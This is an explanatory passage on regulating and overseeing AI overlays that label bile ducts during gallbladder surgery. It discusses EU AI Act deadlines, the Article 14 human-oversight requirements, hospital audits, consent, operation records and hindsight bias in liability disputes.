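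The high-risk rules do not yet apply to such products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). Models lawfully on sale before then can stay on sale without the additional duties unless their design changes significantly, so some overlays may remain outside the rules for years.

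The Omnibus exempted AI in industrial machinery from most of the high-risk rules. Medical devices got no such exemption, although the industry had lobbied for a single route through device law, as MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) acknowledges. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so a function that only assists the user no longer counts automatically if its failure poses no risk to health. The maker of a duct overlay could hardly rely on this change, since a wrong label can contribute to a serious injury. These rules may change again before 2028. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a pending proposal to make device law the primary framework.

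Article 14 of the AI Act deals with human oversight. It requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that suit the risk and the setting. Applied to gallbladder surgery, its main requirements might look like this:

| The person overseeing the system must be able to | What a duct overlay would need |
|---|---|
| Understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Published error rates for each duct, including in inflamed tissue, and a visible sign when the program gives no answer |
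| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Training that includes wrong labels |
| Interpret its output correctly | A clear statement that uncoloured tissue is not necessarily safe, and confidence figures that surgeons won't misread |
| Disregard or override its output | No need for the program's agreement before a clip or cut |
| Interrupt it | A pedal or button that removes the colour at once |

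Existing products largely let the surgeon ignore the colour or switch it off, which is easy to provide, but showing the surgeon when to ignore it is much harder. A maker cannot publish an error rate for a duct variant that appears ten times in its data, and an off switch doesn't help a surgeon who has no reason to use it. Article 14 also sets no minimum accuracy or time for checking. If a company met it with a long manual and an off switch, the surgeon would have formal oversight but little chance of catching an error.

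On a stricter reading, "effectively" should mean that surgeons reject wrong labels in tests. A maker could show this by inserting errors into recordings and counting how many surgeons noticed them before the clip was applied. This reading would bring the article close to meaningful human control, and the test results would give a court better evidence of who was in control than the surgeon's job title. But neither device law nor the AI Act decides who compensates an injured patient, which is largely a matter for liability law. An overlay could therefore comply with both laws and still leave a dispute over fault.

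### Validation, consent and records

In their white paper, Hashimoto and colleagues want each hospital to set up a committee of clinicians, AI specialists and patients to review AI systems before use and audit them regularly afterwards. The committee should examine what kinds of error a system makes as well as how often. They also suggest a chief health AI officer to oversee all of a hospital's AI systems, and staff to monitor their use on the wards and in operating rooms, much as clinical pharmacists monitor drugs. Small hospitals may not be able to afford this, so Hashimoto and colleagues look to professional societies and insurers for help.

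Audits need to count wrong labels, because bile duct injuries are too rare for one hospital to tell quickly whether an overlay has increased them. Wrong labels are more common. If experts reviewed 100 recordings a year, they would probably notice a rise in wrong duct labels from 10% to 20% within the first year.

The white paper also recommends that surgeons obtain certification for particular AI tools. Because a surgeon cannot inspect a network's reasoning, the training would focus on the tool's known failures and when to override it. Certification would give courts a clearer benchmark for judging surgeons, but it could also shift more of the blame for the tool's errors onto them. A hospital could cite the certificate as proof that the surgeon knew the risks, even if the course never covered the error that occurred.

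Hashimoto and colleagues say that when seeking consent, the surgeon should explain what the AI does, what could go wrong, how the surgeon will check it, what the alternatives are and how much experience the surgeon has with it. For a duct overlay, the surgeon might tell the patient that software will suggest where the duct lies, that it is sometimes wrong, and that the surgeon will confirm the anatomy separately before cutting. No study has shown that the overlay makes injury less likely, so the surgeon could not honestly say whether it does. Consent to these risks does not excuse negligence, and a surgeon who fails to confirm the anatomy has not done the operation the patient agreed to.

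None of this settles a dispute about a particular operation unless somebody can reconstruct it. The white paper's recommendations include audits and plans for responding to incidents, but not a record of each operation. *Auditable medical AI in surgery* (2026) takes up the gap, arguing that after an adverse event investigators will need to know on what basis a system gave its output, from which source and when. For an overlay, a useful record would contain:

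- the software version and its settings;
- the original video and the colours as they appeared on the screen, with the delay between them;
- the program's confidence, and any periods when it gave no answer;
- when the team switched the display on or off;
- the time of each clip and cut, and any warning that the surgeon overrode.

Rerunning the program on the saved video is not an adequate substitute for a record of what it displayed during the operation. An updated version may colour the duct correctly where the old one did not, and a faster computer may not reproduce a delay that mattered. The record also needs protection from alteration, and the patient's side needs a way to obtain it. In the TruDi litigation, court orders kept reporters from seeing the surgeon's records and some of the material behind the claims.

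Even a complete record can show only that the main duct appeared in green on a second screen for 40 seconds, not whether the surgeon looked at that screen or believed it. Surgeons may also resist recording if they expect lawyers to use the recordings mainly against them.

Cahill and colleagues warn of a "liability trap", in which people who already know about an injury watch the video of the operation and see an error that seems obvious. AI could make this worse by marking anatomy that no unaided surgeon could realistically have recognised at the time. The legal standard is reasonable performance, not perfect or superhuman performance. Reviewers could reduce hindsight bias by watching the recording at normal speed, in the colours the surgeon saw, mixed in with recordings of uneventful operations. They would decide at each clip whether they would have gone ahead, before learning which patient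 was injured.
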